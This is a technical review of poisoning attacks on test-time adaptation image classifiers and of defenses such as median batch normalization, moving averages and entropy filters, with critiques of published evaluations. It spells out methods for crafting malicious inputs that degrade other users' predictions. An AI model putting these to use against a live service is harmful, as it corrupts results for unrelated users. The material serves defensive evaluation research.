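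A median is hard to attack by gradient search, but it may be easier to attack in other ways. In the earlier example with activations of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, replacing the 5 with 20 doubled the mean. The same change leaves the median at 3, but replacing the 5 with 0 moves the median to 2. A defense-aware attacker would therefore push malicious activations across the middle of the batch, not just far from it. Gradient search doesn't reveal this because a small change to any value except the middle one leaves the median unchanged. To get a useful gradient, the attacker could spread it over all activations near the median, or average over random perturbations as Tramèr and colleagues did. The service's model should still use the exact median, so that the test measures the real defense. The next section describes how Park and colleagues tested their median-based defense against an attacker who knew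 about it.

A filter presents a similar obstacle. Suppose that the service learns only from inputs with an entropy H below 0.4. An image with an entropy of 0.6 has no effect on the weights, and a slightly lower entropy wouldn't change that, so the search has no reason to lower it. For the gradient, the attacker can replace the all-or-nothing rule with a smooth weight:

w = 1 / (1 + e^((H − 0.4)/0.1))

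At an entropy of 0.6, w is 0.12 and its slope is about −1.05, so the attacker knows that lowering the entropy will help. The attacker must still check the finished images against the real threshold.

For the weight update, the attacker needs to know how a malicious pixel x affects a victim's loss L by changing the updated scale γ′. Since γ′ = γ − η · ∂H/∂γ, the effect through this route is

−η · (∂L/∂γ′) · (∂²H/∂γ∂x)

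with H now the average entropy over the batch. Treating γ′ as equal to γ, as DIA's simplified form does, sets this whole term to zero. The omission may matter little within one batch but much more over hundreds, so the attacker should compute the gradient across several updates. If that takes too much memory, the attacker can alternate between designing images and running the update, as Chen and colleagues did.

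The necessary stream length depends on the defense. Su and colleagues tested a defense that keeps an exponential moving average (EMA) of the weights, with each update retaining 99.9% of the old average. After 10 updates, only 1% of the average comes from the new weights, and after 100 updates it is still less than 10%. A test of ten batches would therefore mostly measure the source model. If a defense resets the model, the test must continue past the first reset to measure the effect of resetting, and measuring the error just after a reset will show no damage. An attacker who knows the schedule could submit malicious inputs right after each reset, so that the damage lasts as long as possible.

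The timing of the malicious inputs matters too. In 2024, Su and colleagues attacked EATA, a method from Niu and colleagues that skips high-entropy inputs. EATA's error rate on CIFAR10-C was 50.97% when the poisoned batches arrived in a burst, compared with 45.20% when they were spread evenly. For another method, RPL, the burst did less damage than the even spread.

The easiest check is whether the defense-aware attack is at least as strong as the plain one, yet researchers have missed it. Croce and colleagues point out that the inventors of AID-Purifier reported a defense-aware attack that was no stronger than their plain one. A better attack on the same defense lowered its accuracy to 43.8%, compared with 56.0% for images transferred from the static model. Su and colleagues found that a better-informed attack can also be weaker in test-time adaptation. When they gave TePA's high-entropy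 attack a surrogate that followed the service's model, along with their constraint on the features, EATA's error rate fell from 23.37% to 21.37%. They suspect that the images had such high entropy that the filter discarded them. Researchers should report whichever of the two results is worse for the defense.

### Knowledge of the defense and access to the weights

A white-box attack is not necessarily the harshest test of a defense. An attacker can have the current weights and still not exploit the defense's weaknesses, while a grey-box attacker can know exactly how the defense works. Su and colleagues' results for EATA, which had an error rate of 18.03% on CIFAR10-C without an attack, separate access to the weights from use of the defense's weaknesses.

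| Malicious images | Designed on a surrogate (grey-box) | Designed on the current weights (white-box) |
|---|---|---|
| High entropy (NHE), which the filter tends to discard | 29.73% | 28.73% |
| Confidently wrong (BLE), designed to pass the filter | 45.20% | 52.32% |

Choosing images that could pass the filter raised the error rate by at least 15 points, while access to the current weights raised it by at most 7. A white-box test with high-entropy images would have made EATA look much safer than it was against an attacker who had less access but chose images that could pass the filter.

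Chen and colleagues assume an attacker who knows the whole updating procedure but not the random numbers that the defense draws later. For a TTA service that resets randomly chosen weights, the attacker would know how often each weight is reset but not which ones will be reset next. A fair test would let the attacker average over many possible draws, and would state separately whether the attacker also saw the current weights.

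## Robust batch-normalization statistics

Attacks on batch statistics work because a few extreme activations can shift the mean that a normalization layer subtracts from every input in the batch. In 2024, Park and colleagues proposed median batch normalization (MedBN), which replaces the mean with the median because extreme values can't move it as easily. Other defenses keep the mean but mix it with older statistics that the current batch can't affect.

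### How MedBN works

For each channel in each normalization layer, the service does the following:

1. It collects the channel's activations z at every position in every image of the batch.
2. It finds their median η.
3. It computes ρ², the average of (z − η)² over the same activations.
4. It normalizes each activation with these two values in place of μ and σ²:

z′ = γ · (z − η) / √(ρ² + ε) + β

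The rest of the TTA method stays the same. TENT, for example, still computes the entropy of the predictions and adjusts γ and β. MedBN needs no retraining and works with any method that normalizes with batch statistics.

Every image supplies the same number of activations to a channel, so if 40 of 200 images are malicious, the attacker controls 20% of the values in each median. The attacker also controls 20% of the values in step 3, which still takes an average.

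### What the theorem covers

Park and colleagues prove a theorem about a set of n numbers, m of which an attacker can choose freely. It has two parts:

- A single malicious number is enough to move the mean by any amount.
- If fewer than half of the numbers are malicious, they can move the median only by a limited amount.

For the first part, suppose the attacker sets all m numbers to the benign mean plus L. The overall mean then exceeds the benign mean by mL/n, and the attacker can make L as large as they like. For the second part, suppose the median were larger than every benign number. The benign numbers, which make up more than half of the set, would all lie below the median. This is impossible because at most half of the numbers in a set can lie below its median. The same argument rules out a median smaller than every benign number, so the median always lies between the smallest and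 the largest benign number.

Suppose that a channel has eight benign activations, 1 to 8, and that the attacker adds a ninth with the value 100.

| | Benign values only | With the malicious value |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.5 | 15.1 |
| Median | 4.5 | 5 |
| Ordinary scale σ | 2.3 | 30.1 |
| MedBN's scale ρ | 2.3 | 31.7 |

The median hardly moves, as the theorem promises. But the scale grows almost fourteenfold, and the theorem places no limit on it. MedBN's scale is even slightly larger than the ordinary one. It can never be smaller, because

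ρ² = σ² + (μ − η)²

and the last term is never negative.

With γ = 1 and β = 0, the benign activation of 8 had a normalized value of 1.53 before the attack. Ordinary normalization now gives −0.24, which has the wrong sign, while MedBN gives 0.09, which has the right sign but is close to zero. Under MedBN, the range of the eight benign activations shrinks from between −1.53 and 1.53 to between −0.13 and 0.09, so later layers have much less to distinguish them by. An attacker who controls two values can shrink the range like this without moving the center. If the malicious values are −91 and 100, the mean and the median both stay at 4.5, but the scale rises to 42.8.

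The theorem also assumes that the attacker can't change the activations of other users' benign images. This holds in the first normalization layer, but in every later layer those activations have already been normalized with statistics that the attacker helped to set.

In practice, the scale held up better than this example suggests. Park and colleagues measured how far malicious images moved the statistics in each layer of a ResNet-26 on CIFAR10-C. In the deeper layers, both the center and the scale moved less with MedBN than with ordinary normalization. Their plots of the images' features also showed that malicious images became outliers in the deeper layers with ordinary normalization but stayed close to the benign ones with MedBN. A steadier center in the early layers probably reduces how far malicious images drift from benign ones in later layers. However, these measurements cover only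 the images that one attack found, and another attack might target the scale directly.

### Small shifts that get past a median

The theorem's limit on the median still leaves the attacker some room. Let e be the malicious share of the activations, and suppose that the attacker places all of them above the median. Half of all the values must lie below the median, and these are then all benign. Since benign values make up 1 − e of the total, the median lies at the benign quantile

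q = 1 / (2(1 − e))

With no malicious values, the median sits at the 0.5 quantile of the benign activations. With a malicious share of 20%, it can move to the 0.625 quantile. If the benign activations follow a normal distribution, the median shifts by 0.14 standard deviations at a malicious share of 10%, 0.32 at 20%, and 0.97 at 40%. The attacker can cause the full shift with activations only slightly above the new quantile, so none of them needs to look extreme.

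The attacker can try to shift every channel by 0.32 standard deviations, choosing the direction separately for each. Researchers in distributed learning have found that many small shifts can do serious damage. In that setting, many computers, called workers, train copies of a model and send their parameters to a server, which combines them. The simplest server averages the parameters, so a single corrupted worker can ruin the result. Some servers therefore average only the values nearest the median.

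Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019), in *A Little Is Enough*, circumvented this defense and two related ones. In their attack, every corrupted worker reports the same value, a moderate distance from the mean, so that some honest workers lie further out. Earlier work had assumed that an attacker must change some parameters a lot. In their example, 24 of 50 workers are corrupted, so the attacker needs only two honest workers with values beyond the malicious one to make a majority of 26. They calculate that a shift of 1.75 standard deviations will usually achieve this. That figure is a little too high because they divide by all 50 workers, and dividing by the 26 honest ones gives about 1.43. The attack doesn't depend on the exact figure, since they report that a shift of one standard deviation can sometimes be enough. With 20% of the workers corrupted, they lowered the accuracy of a CIFAR10 model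 by 50%.

The same attack would be harder on MedBN. A corrupted worker can report any number for any parameter, but a malicious image has to produce all its activations by passing through the network, so the attacker can't set each one independently. The shifts in distributed learning also add up over many rounds of training, whereas TeBN with MedBN computes a new median for every batch. Even so, a bounded shift isn't necessarily safe. Park and colleagues cite this work as evidence that misbehaving workers are dangerous, yet they say the median's effectiveness in distributed learning has been verified. They did not test an attack based on small shifts of the median.

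### Protection against DIA

The main tests assumed a white-box attacker who used DIA and also had access to the batch and the correct labels. The malicious images could contain any valid pixel values, and all the benign images had the most severe level of corruption. The following results are for TeBN under an instant attack on batches of 200 images.

| Benchmark and malicious images | Center | Error rate without an attack | Error rate under the indiscriminate attack | Attack success rate, targeted |
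|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10-C, 40 | Mean | 14.92% | 31.02% | 83.91% |
| CIFAR10-C, 40 | Median | 15.19% | 22.34% | 19.16% |
| CIFAR100-C, 40 | Mean | 40.08% | 59.80% | 91.78% |
| CIFAR100-C, 40 | Median | 40.77% | 48.55% | 2.80% |
| ImageNet-C, 20 | Mean | 66.62% | 81.46% | 97.78% |
| ImageNet-C, 20 | Median | 69.55% | 69.74% | 0.36% |

MedBN did best against the targeted attack on ImageNet-C, where the attack failed every time on 13 of the 15 types of corruption. It protected less fully against the indiscriminate attack, which still raised the error rate on CIFAR10-C by about 7 percentage points, compared with 16 when the service used the mean.

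MedBN's protection weakened as the attacker controlled more of the batch. On CIFAR10-C, the targeted attack succeeded 7.07% of the time with 10 malicious images and 38.27% of the time with 80. With the mean instead of the median, the rates were 21.60% and 99.47%. The indiscriminate attack with 80 malicious images raised the error rate to 34.24% despite MedBN. Small batches were also easier to attack. When Park and colleagues cut the batch to 16 images, about 20% of them malicious, the success rate against MedBN rose to 29.14% on CIFAR10-C, and from 2.80% to 12.65% on CIFAR100-C.

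MedBN worked on more than one architecture. With 40 malicious images, it cut the attack success rate from 86.67% to 24.53% for a WideResNet-28 on CIFAR10-C, and from 96.67% to 3.07% for a ResNeXt-29 on CIFAR100-C. It also helped in semantic segmentation of street scenes, in which a model labels every pixel. One of the three images in each batch was malicious, and the attacker tried to change the label of a single pixel in another image. MedBN cut the success rate of this attack from 69.17% to zero.

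Limiting the malicious changes to 8 of 255 brightness levels, which keeps the images inconspicuous, lowered the attack's success rate from 83.91% to 58.00% against normalization with the mean, but only from 19.16% to 16.13% against MedBN.

### When the attack continues

The cumulative attack ran over 50 batches for each type of corruption in CIFAR10-C. Its targeted form had a success rate of 19.20% against TeBN with MedBN and 18.80% against TENT with MedBN, nearly the same as the instant version.

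The published average error rates for the indiscriminate attack on CIFAR10-C don't match the results for the individual corruption types. For TeBN, the published averages are 35.30% with the mean and 27.22% with MedBN, but the 15 separate results average 31.01% and 22.34%. These recalculated averages are almost identical to those under the instant attack, as expected for a method that carries nothing over between batches. TENT's recalculated average is 31.35% with the mean, up from 28.13% under the instant attack, and 20.83% with MedBN, up from 20.30%.

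On CIFAR100-C, TeBN's error rate with MedBN was 38.55% under the cumulative attack, lower than its 40.77% with no attack. With the mean, it was 52.04% under the cumulative attack and 59.80% under the instant attack. Nothing about TeBN explains these differences, so the figures are poor evidence of how well MedBN withstands a longer attack.

More importantly, Park and colleagues' cumulative attack used DIA's approximation that the weights stay the same during the update. The attacker therefore designed each set of images to disturb the statistics of its own batch, and any lasting damage to γ and β was a by-product. MedBN doesn't remove the malicious inputs' contribution to TENT's gradient, and these tests don't show how well it would withstand an attacker who designs images to change the weights.

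### The cost when nobody attacks

Park and colleagues describe the loss of accuracy as negligible. That is fair for the two CIFAR benchmarks, where MedBN raised TeBN's error rate by less than one percentage point. On ImageNet-C, it raised TeBN's error rate by about 3 points, from 66.62% to 69.55%, and the cost was higher for methods that also update weights:

| Method on ImageNet-C, no attack | Error rate with the mean | Error rate with MedBN |
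|---|---|---|
| TeBN | 66.62% | 69.55% |
| TENT | 61.08% | 68.38% |
| ETA, which skips high-entropy inputs | 59.13% | 66.20% |
| SoTTA, which skips low-confidence inputs | 60.87% | 64.39% |

TENT's gradient step lowered the error rate by 5.5 points compared with TeBN when both used the mean, but by only 1.2 points when both used MedBN. TENT with MedBN was also less accurate than plain TeBN, which takes less compute. An operator who expects few attacks would thus give up most of TENT's benefit on this benchmark by using MedBN.

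The likely reason is that the network learned its weights with means. If a channel's activations are skewed, their mean and median differ even when every image is benign, so later layers receive values slightly different from those they were trained on. Training the source model with medians might help, but the operator would then need the training data, which TTA is supposed to do without.

### Making the scale robust as well

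The median absolute deviation (MAD) would close the gap in the theorem. The service subtracts the median from each activation, ignores the sign of the result, and takes the median again:

MAD = median of |z − η|

In the example with activations of 1 to 8, the MAD is 2. After the attacker adds the value 100, the MAD is still 2, but ρ rises to 31.7.

When Park and colleagues used the MAD for the scale, the targeted attack on CIFAR10-C succeeded only 2.93% of the time, compared with 19.16% for MedBN. This suggests that the unprotected scale accounted for much of the attacker's remaining success. But the error rate without an attack rose to 18.40% on CIFAR10-C, 46.13% on CIFAR100-C and 85.08% on ImageNet-C. Because these error rates were already so high, the MAD version also made more mistakes than MedBN under the indiscriminate attack on all three datasets. Park and colleagues therefore kept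 the average in step 3.

Some of this loss may be avoidable. For normally distributed values, the MAD is only about 0.67 standard deviations, so dividing by it makes every normalized activation about 1.5 times too large for the later layers. Statisticians usually multiply the MAD by 1.48 to correct for this. Park and colleagues' formula omits this factor, and they report no results with it. The correction wouldn't solve the whole problem, though, because real activations are often far from normally distributed.

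### Mixing in older statistics

A service can also reduce the attacker's influence by giving the current batch less weight. One way is to keep an EMA of the statistics, which starts at the source model's values:

new average = α · old average + (1 − α) · current batch

The service does this for the mean and the variance of each channel. Park and colleagues set α to 0.8, so the current batch supplied only a fifth of each statistic.

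Wu and colleagues had proposed a related defense along with DIA, which later work calls mDIA. It mixes the batch with fixed statistics from the source model:

mean used = τ · source mean + (1 − τ) · batch mean

and likewise for the variance. The source statistics date from training, so the attacker can't change them. When Wu and colleagues examined the statistics layer by layer, they saw that DIA disturbed mainly the later layers, so they used only source statistics in the last few. On ImageNet-C, accuracy began to fall only when τ rose above 0.6. Combining both measures roughly halved the success rate of a targeted attack with 20 malicious images. They acknowledged that this had not fully solved the problem and that more malicious images might still succeed.

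Using only source statistics would completely block attacks that work through the batch statistics, but it isn't practical, even for a method that keeps updating γ and β. Wu and colleagues found that it eliminated the gains from adaptation for every method they tested.

The next table compares these defenses under the same instant attacks, without weight updates. Each cell gives the CIFAR10-C result, followed by the ImageNet-C result.

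| Statistics | Error rate without an attack | Error rate under the indiscriminate attack | Attack success rate, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedBN | 15.19%, 69.55% | 22.34%, 69.74% | 19.16%, 0.36% |
| Median with MAD | 18.40%, 85.08% | 23.46%, 84.99% | 2.93%, 0.27% |
| EMA of means and variances | 14.87%, 68.35% | 21.65%, 73.21% | 18.18%, 11.02% |
| mDIA | 15.31%, 66.62% | 27.96%, 77.28% | 33.91%, 32.18% |
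| EMA with MedBN | 15.14%, 70.18% | 17.77%, 70.22% | 8.67%, 0.27% |
| mDIA with MedBN | 15.20%, 68.27% | 19.06%, 69.24% | 8.76%, 1.07% |

On CIFAR10-C, the EMA did slightly better than MedBN in all three columns, although it still used the mean. On ImageNet-C, MedBN gave much better protection. Combining the two worked well because the median limits how far an attacker can shift the statistics, and the EMA reduces every shift by the same factor, including the small ones that the median lets through in full. The EMA alone sets no upper limit, so an attacker who can push the batch mean five times as far gets the full effect back.

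The EMA carries part of each batch's statistics into later batches, so an attacker can build up a shift over time, which an instant attack doesn't test. If the attacker shifts the batch mean by the same amount in ten successive batches, the average moves by 89% of that amount, compared with 20% after one batch. The cumulative indiscriminate attack gave some evidence of this, raising the EMA's error rate on CIFAR10-C to 24.06% (again averaging the separate results), compared with 21.65% under the instant attack. The cumulative targeted attack did no better than the instant one, with a success rate of 16.13%, but the attacker chose a new victim and label in each batch, so the shifts had no common direction. An attacker who wanted the same wrong label every time could push the average steadily in one direction.

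A higher α would slow this down, but it would also slow adaptation. With α at 0.8, the source model still supplies a third of each statistic after five batches. If the weather changes suddenly, the service will normalize the first snowy images mostly with statistics from before the snow.

### A defense-aware attack that was weaker

Park and colleagues also tried an attack designed with knowledge of MedBN. They added a penalty to DIA's loss:

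|median of the malicious values − median of the benign values|

The attacker then had to find images that served the attack while keeping the two medians close. Against TENT with MedBN on CIFAR10-C, the attack success rate fell from 18.36% to 7.47%. The paper concluded that MedBN was also robust to defense-aware attacks.

That doesn't follow from the result. An attacker can leave out the penalty and return to 18.36%, so the weaker attack doesn't show the worst that an attacker could do. The penalty also reduced the attack's success rate against ordinary normalization, from 72.36% to 31.87%, so it seems to have weakened the attack in general.

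MedBN doesn't reject any images, so every malicious activation counts in the median and the scale, however unusual it is. To move the overall median, an attacker needs malicious activations on one side of it, and the penalty discourages that. The penalty would make sense against a detector that rejected images whose activations had an unusual median, because the attacker would then gain by making the malicious images look normal.

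The plain white-box attack was the better of the two tests. In each step, Park and colleagues recomputed the statistics with the median and took the gradient through them, so the attacker was already searching for images that harm a model with MedBN. In principle, this meets the first requirement of a defense-aware evaluation. MedBN should therefore be judged by the figures of 18.36% for TENT and 19.16% for TeBN, provided that the search worked properly.

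### Did the search work properly?

When batch normalization uses the median as a channel's center, the center's gradient is zero with respect to every activation except the middle one. In a layer with 32 × 32 positions, a batch of 200 images supplies 204,800 activations per channel. If 20% of the images are malicious, the middle activation in the first normalization layer will belong to a benign image in roughly four channels out of five. In those channels, the attacker can't use the gradient to work out how to move the center.

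The attacker still gets some guidance through the scale, because each activation contributes to ρ². Changing an activation z slightly changes ρ² in proportion to z − η, so the attacker can learn to push activations away from the median, but has much more difficulty learning to push them across it, as a small-shift attack requires. The 19.16% success rate may therefore reflect mainly what an attacker can do through the scale. Using the MAD removes that guidance too, so the attack's very low success rate in that case could mean either that the defense is strong or that the search had almost no guidance.

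The search was also short. Park and colleagues ran 100 steps, each of which could change a pixel by 1/255 of its full range, so a pixel could move at most 39% of the range from its starting value even though the attack was nominally unrestricted. Wu and colleagues ran 500 steps of the same size, enough to cross the whole range. With 40 malicious images on CIFAR10-C, they reported a success rate of 92.80% against TeBN, compared with Park and colleagues' 83.91%. Wu and colleagues also used less severe corruption, so the longer search may not be the only reason for the difference.

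On ImageNet-C, the attacker's search for harmful inputs seems to have failed, because TENT with MedBN had an error rate of 68.38% without an attack and 68.01% under the indiscriminate attack meant to raise it. The results on CIFAR10-C do not show another warning sign, a less informed attacker doing better. The attack success rate against TENT with MedBN fell from 18.36% to 11.20% when the attacker had only the source model's weights.

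A stronger test would spread the median's gradient over nearby activations, run for longer, and include an attack optimized only to inflate the scale. It would also test the defense on images designed against ordinary normalization, which take almost no effort to make because the attacker's gradients work normally there.

### Later tests

Nguyen and Nguyen report a success rate of around 90% for their 2026 attack and describe it as robust against existing defenses. Their attacker designs the malicious images on a local copy of the source model, without knowing which TTA method the service runs. A median in the service's model therefore can't interfere with the gradients the attacker computes.

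The 90% figure isn't specific to MedBN, and it isn't directly comparable with the 19.16% for DIA because the victims' inputs carry the attacker's trigger. Even so, operators shouldn't treat the low success rates of the 2024 search as an upper limit on the risk, given that search's weaknesses.

*Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) uses TENT with MedBN as a baseline, with a ResNet-18 and batches of 64. It replaces up to 100% of the images in each batch with adversarial versions of themselves. This is a different threat, because a fully adversarial batch has no benign inputs to protect, and the theorem's guarantee ends once half of the batch is malicious.

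### Models without batch normalization

All of these defenses assume that the network has batch-normalization layers. Many newer image models, including most vision transformers, use layer normalization instead, which computes the mean and variance over the features of a single input. An attacker therefore can't use these statistics to affect predictions on other users' images, and replacing the mean with a median would add no protection.

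An attacker can still influence the model through its weights if the service updates it on shared inputs. Layer normalization has its own scales and shifts, which a method like TENT can adjust. Wu and colleagues note that an attack on a model without batch normalization must account for the weight update, because the simplified form of DIA leaves the attacker with nothing to optimize. A low success rate for that form of DIA on such a model would therefore not be evidence that the model is safe.

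## Filtering inputs by entropy and confidence

Robust statistics limit how far a malicious image can disturb its own batch, but the image still contributes to the gradient that changes γ and β for later users. An input filter limits this by choosing which images the model learns from. EATA, SAR and SoTTA, three TTA methods from 2022 and 2023, skip images on which the model is uncertain, to keep noisy images from spoiling the adaptation. Malicious images are harder to filter out than noisy ones because an attacker can design an image that the model labels wrongly with high confidence.

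### EATA's two filters

EATA grew out of an experiment with TENT. Niu and colleagues sorted corrupted ImageNet images by entropy, adapted the model to only some of them, and found that learning from the most uncertain ones could make it less accurate. EATA therefore multiplies each image's entropy loss by a weight:

w = e^(E₀ − H) if H < E₀, and 0 otherwise

EATA skips every image whose prediction entropy H is at least the threshold E₀ = 0.4 · ln(C), which is 40% of the maximum entropy for C classes. With 10 classes, E₀ is about 0.92. If the model spreads the remaining probability evenly, an image then passes when its top class gets about 81% or more. The weight rises from 1 at the threshold to 2.5 for a completely certain prediction with 10 classes, or to 16 with 1,000 classes.

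The second filter saves computation by skipping images that would teach the model little. EATA keeps an EMA, m, of the class probabilities of the images it has learned from:

m ← 0.1 · (average prediction in the new batch) + 0.9 · m

EATA skips an image if the cosine similarity between the image's prediction and m reaches 0.4 on CIFAR-10, or 0.05 on ImageNet. (Cosine similarity is 1 for two lists with the same proportions and 0 for two lists with no class in common.) If m is spread evenly over ten classes, a completely certain prediction has a similarity of 0.32 and passes. Once one class makes up about 13% of m, certain predictions of that class reach 0.4 and are skipped. The filter can therefore stop an attacker who pushes every malicious image into one class, although Niu and colleagues designed it for efficiency.

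With no attacker, the filters improve accuracy, whereas MedBN reduces it. On ImageNet-C with the heaviest Gaussian noise, TENT had an error rate of 71.6% and computed gradients for all 50,000 images. The entropy filter cut the error rate to 65.7% and the number of images to 26,694. Adding the redundancy filter reduced them to 65.0% and 19,121. EATA also penalizes changes to important weights, and Park and colleagues call the version without this penalty ETA.

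### SAR's sharpness-aware updates

Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, examined cases in which TENT collapses and the model ends up giving every image the same label. As a model began to collapse, its gradients suddenly grew and then shrank almost to zero. Skipping images with large gradients would require a different threshold for each model and type of corruption, because the normal size of a gradient varies with both. Entropy always lies between 0 and ln(C) for C classes, so their method, SAR, uses EATA's entropy threshold instead, without the weights.

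Some images with low entropy still have large gradients, and the filter lets them through. SAR tries to make the model less sensitive to them with sharpness-aware updates. Where TENT minimizes the entropy at the current weights θ, SAR minimizes the highest entropy that any small change to the weights could produce:

max H(θ + e), over all changes e with a length of at most 0.05

Finding the exact maximum would take too long, so each update approximates it:

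1. Compute the gradient g of the entropy at θ.
2. Move a distance of 0.05 in the direction of g, which raises the entropy.
3. Compute the gradient again at that point.
4. Return to θ and apply the second gradient there.

Repeated updates of this kind move γ and β toward a flat region of the loss, where a bad update should change the predictions less. In a test on ImageNet-C sorted by class, so that the model saw long runs of the same kind of object, a ResNet-50 with group normalization reached 24.6% accuracy with plain entropy minimization, 31.7% with the filter, and 37.0% with both the filter and sharpness-aware updates. SAR took 115 seconds to process 50,000 images, compared with 110 for TENT. SAR also has a rule for restoring the weights after a collapse.

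### SoTTA's confident and balanced sample

*SoTTA* (2023) observes that models tend to be less confident about noisy images than about benign ones, especially when the noisy images are very unlike the benign data. It therefore learns only from images with high softmax confidence, which it keeps in a memory balanced across the predicted classes. Confidence ignores how the model spreads probability among the other classes, but this makes little difference when the top class has nearly all of the probability. SoTTA also uses sharpness-aware updates and an exponential moving average of the batch statistics.

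### Rejected images still affect the statistics

EATA computes an image's entropy from the network's prediction, so it must run the whole batch through the network before it can filter any images. It then updates γ and β using only the images that pass. A malicious image that EATA rejects has therefore already affected μ and σ² for the rest of the batch.

A malicious image can also shift the statistics so that the model becomes less certain about benign images. EATA then skips more of them, and the malicious images that pass the filter supply a larger share of the gradient.

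Niu and colleagues describe a faster version of EATA that runs the full batch once without gradients and then runs only the selected images again. This would keep rejected images out of the statistics used for the gradient. But the other users' predictions would still come from the first pass, which includes the rejected images.

SAR avoids the problem in the models it was designed for, which use group or layer normalization and share no statistics between images. But Park et al. and Su et al. tested it with batch normalization, where its filter has the same gap as EATA's. A service could close the gap by using a memory like SoTTA's and computing the statistics from the selected images alone, but these would still include any malicious image that passed the filter.

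In 2024, Park and colleagues ran DIA's targeted attack on these methods, using ordinary batch normalization means and 20% malicious images (10% on ImageNet-C). DIA works through the batch normalization statistics, and the attack success rates show that the filters did little to stop it.

| Method | CIFAR10-C | CIFAR100-C | ImageNet-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| TENT, no filter | 72.36% | 79.29% | 91.47% |
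| ETA | 75.07% | 79.96% | 94.49% |
| SAR | 77.42% | 81.64% | 64.53% |
| SoTTA | 21.47% | 7.60% | 15.29% |
| EMA of the statistics, no filter | 18.18% | 8.71% | 11.02% |

ETA did no better than TENT. SAR did better only on ImageNet-C, where its error rate under the indiscriminate attack was 77.74%, compared with 72.82% for TENT. SoTTA looks much safer, but averaging the statistics without a filter worked about as well. Park and colleagues also attribute SoTTA's resistance to its averaging.

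Biased batch normalization statistics can make a filter fail even when every image is benign. When ImageNet-C images arrived sorted by class, Niu and colleagues measured 0.9% accuracy for EATA on a ResNet-50 with batch normalization, compared with 18.0% for the unadapted model. With group normalization, EATA reached 31.6%, slightly above the unadapted model's 30.6%.

### Confident predictions can be wrong

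Entropy measures how certain a prediction is, and a wrong prediction can be as certain as a correct one. Suppose that a service with 10 classes learns only from images with an entropy below 0.05 · ln(10), or about 0.115. This is the threshold that Su and colleagues used to test filtering as a defense, and it is eight times stricter than EATA's. If the model gives 99% to one wrong class and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine, the entropy is

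−0.99 · ln(0.99) − 0.01 · ln(0.01/9) ≈ 0.078

and the image passes. With 98% on the wrong class, the entropy is about 0.142 and the service rejects the image. Replacing the wrong class with the right one would change neither number. An attacker who can make the model about 98.4% sure of a wrong answer can get past the filter.

Malicious images may get past an entropy filter even if the attacker ignores it. Park and colleagues plotted the entropy of DIA's images against the size of their gradients, using CIFAR10-C with heavy Gaussian noise. Under both the targeted and the indiscriminate attack, the malicious images clustered at low entropy and small gradients. When 20% of each batch was malicious, they found that malicious images made up at least 15% of those that passed the filters of ETA and SoTTA. A malicious image was therefore at least about 71% as likely to pass as a benign one. These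 images passed even though DIA's loss contains no term that rewards low entropy.

The small gradients also meant that SAR's sharpness-aware updates had little effect, since their purpose is to make the model less sensitive to large gradients. Park and colleagues conclude that such updates don't make the model robust. That seems right for DIA, whose images do their damage through the statistics. But an image with a small gradient also changes the weights very little, so the success of DIA's images in passing a filter is little evidence of how much harm an attacker can do through the weights.

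### Attacks designed for the filter

RTTDP is a better test of attacks that work through the model's weights. Its BLE attack, which uses confidently misclassified images, is the defense-aware one for these methods. Those images can pass an entropy threshold, and because Su and colleagues spread them over many wrong classes, a filter like EATA's second one is less likely to reject them. NHE uses uncertain images, which an entropy threshold is meant to reject.

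The next table gives error rates on benign images when half of the stream was malicious.

| Benchmark and method | No attack | NHE | BLE | Unadapted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10-C, TENT | 19.72% | 73.86% | 54.07% | 43.81% |
| CIFAR10-C, EATA | 18.03% | 29.73% | 45.20% | 43.81% |
| CIFAR10-C, SAR | 18.94% | 24.56% | 26.80% | 43.81% |
| CIFAR100-C, EATA | 32.20% | 37.86% | 47.30% | 46.23% |
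| CIFAR100-C, SAR | 31.62% | 56.09% | 43.25% | 46.23% |
| ImageNet-C, SAR | 61.26% | 72.58% | 64.31% | 82.08% |

On CIFAR10-C, BLE eliminated EATA's benefit and left it slightly worse than a model that never adapts. Testing with standard adversarial examples would not have revealed this. AutoAttack raised EATA's error rate only to 19.12%, and GMSA, which Chen and colleagues had developed for models that update themselves, raised it to at most 22.78%. Extending BLE's search from 40 steps to 60 raised EATA's error rate by less than one percentage point, which at least suggests that the search had converged.

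SAR was more robust than EATA on CIFAR10-C. Sharpness-aware updates may explain the difference, but the comparison doesn't isolate their effect because the two methods also differ in other ways. For instance, EATA gives extra weight to the most certain predictions, which probably helps BLE.

Confidently wrong images aren't always the worst case for a filter. On the other two benchmarks, SAR suffered more from NHE than from BLE, although its filter should reject uncertain images. The constraint that keeps malicious images' features close to those of ordinary images probably also limits how uncertain NHE can make them, so more of them fall below the filter's threshold. Without the constraint, NHE left SAR's error rate on CIFAR100-C practically unchanged at 31.68%, but with it the error rate was 56.09%.

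### How much a threshold adds

EATA and SAR each combine a filter with other changes to TENT. To separate the effects of such components, Su and colleagues ran an ablation that started with plain entropy minimization on CIFAR10-C and added, one at a time, an entropy threshold, data augmentation, weight averaging, and random restoration of weights. They used the strict threshold from the worked example and attacked each version with both NHE and BLE.

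| Version | Error rate under NHE | Error rate under BLE |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy minimization | 73.86% | 54.07% |
| Entropy minimization with threshold | 35.86% | 46.24% |

TENT's error rate was 19.72% without an attack. The threshold removed about 70% of the error that NHE added to this rate, but only 23% of the error that BLE added. Even with the threshold, BLE made the model less accurate than the unadapted one.

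The ablation doesn't measure how much this threshold harms adaptation when nobody attacks. Niu and colleagues tried thresholds between 0.20 and 0.55 times ln(C) for EATA on ImageNet-C and got the best results between 0.4 and 0.5. With lower thresholds, the model had too few images to learn from. A threshold of 0.05 times ln(C) is far below that range, although CIFAR10-C is easier and models tend to make more confident predictions on it. *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive* (2026), a study of TENT and EATA on CIFAR10-C, notes that a reliability filter can change how adaptation behaves as well as how much computation it takes.

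### What filters take away from the attacker

A filter can be useful without catching every malicious image. NHE was the more damaging attack on TENT, and the threshold largely blocked it. If the attacker uses the more damaging of the two attacks in each case, the threshold lowered the error rate from 73.86% to 46.24%. Su and colleagues therefore count thresholds among the effective defenses.

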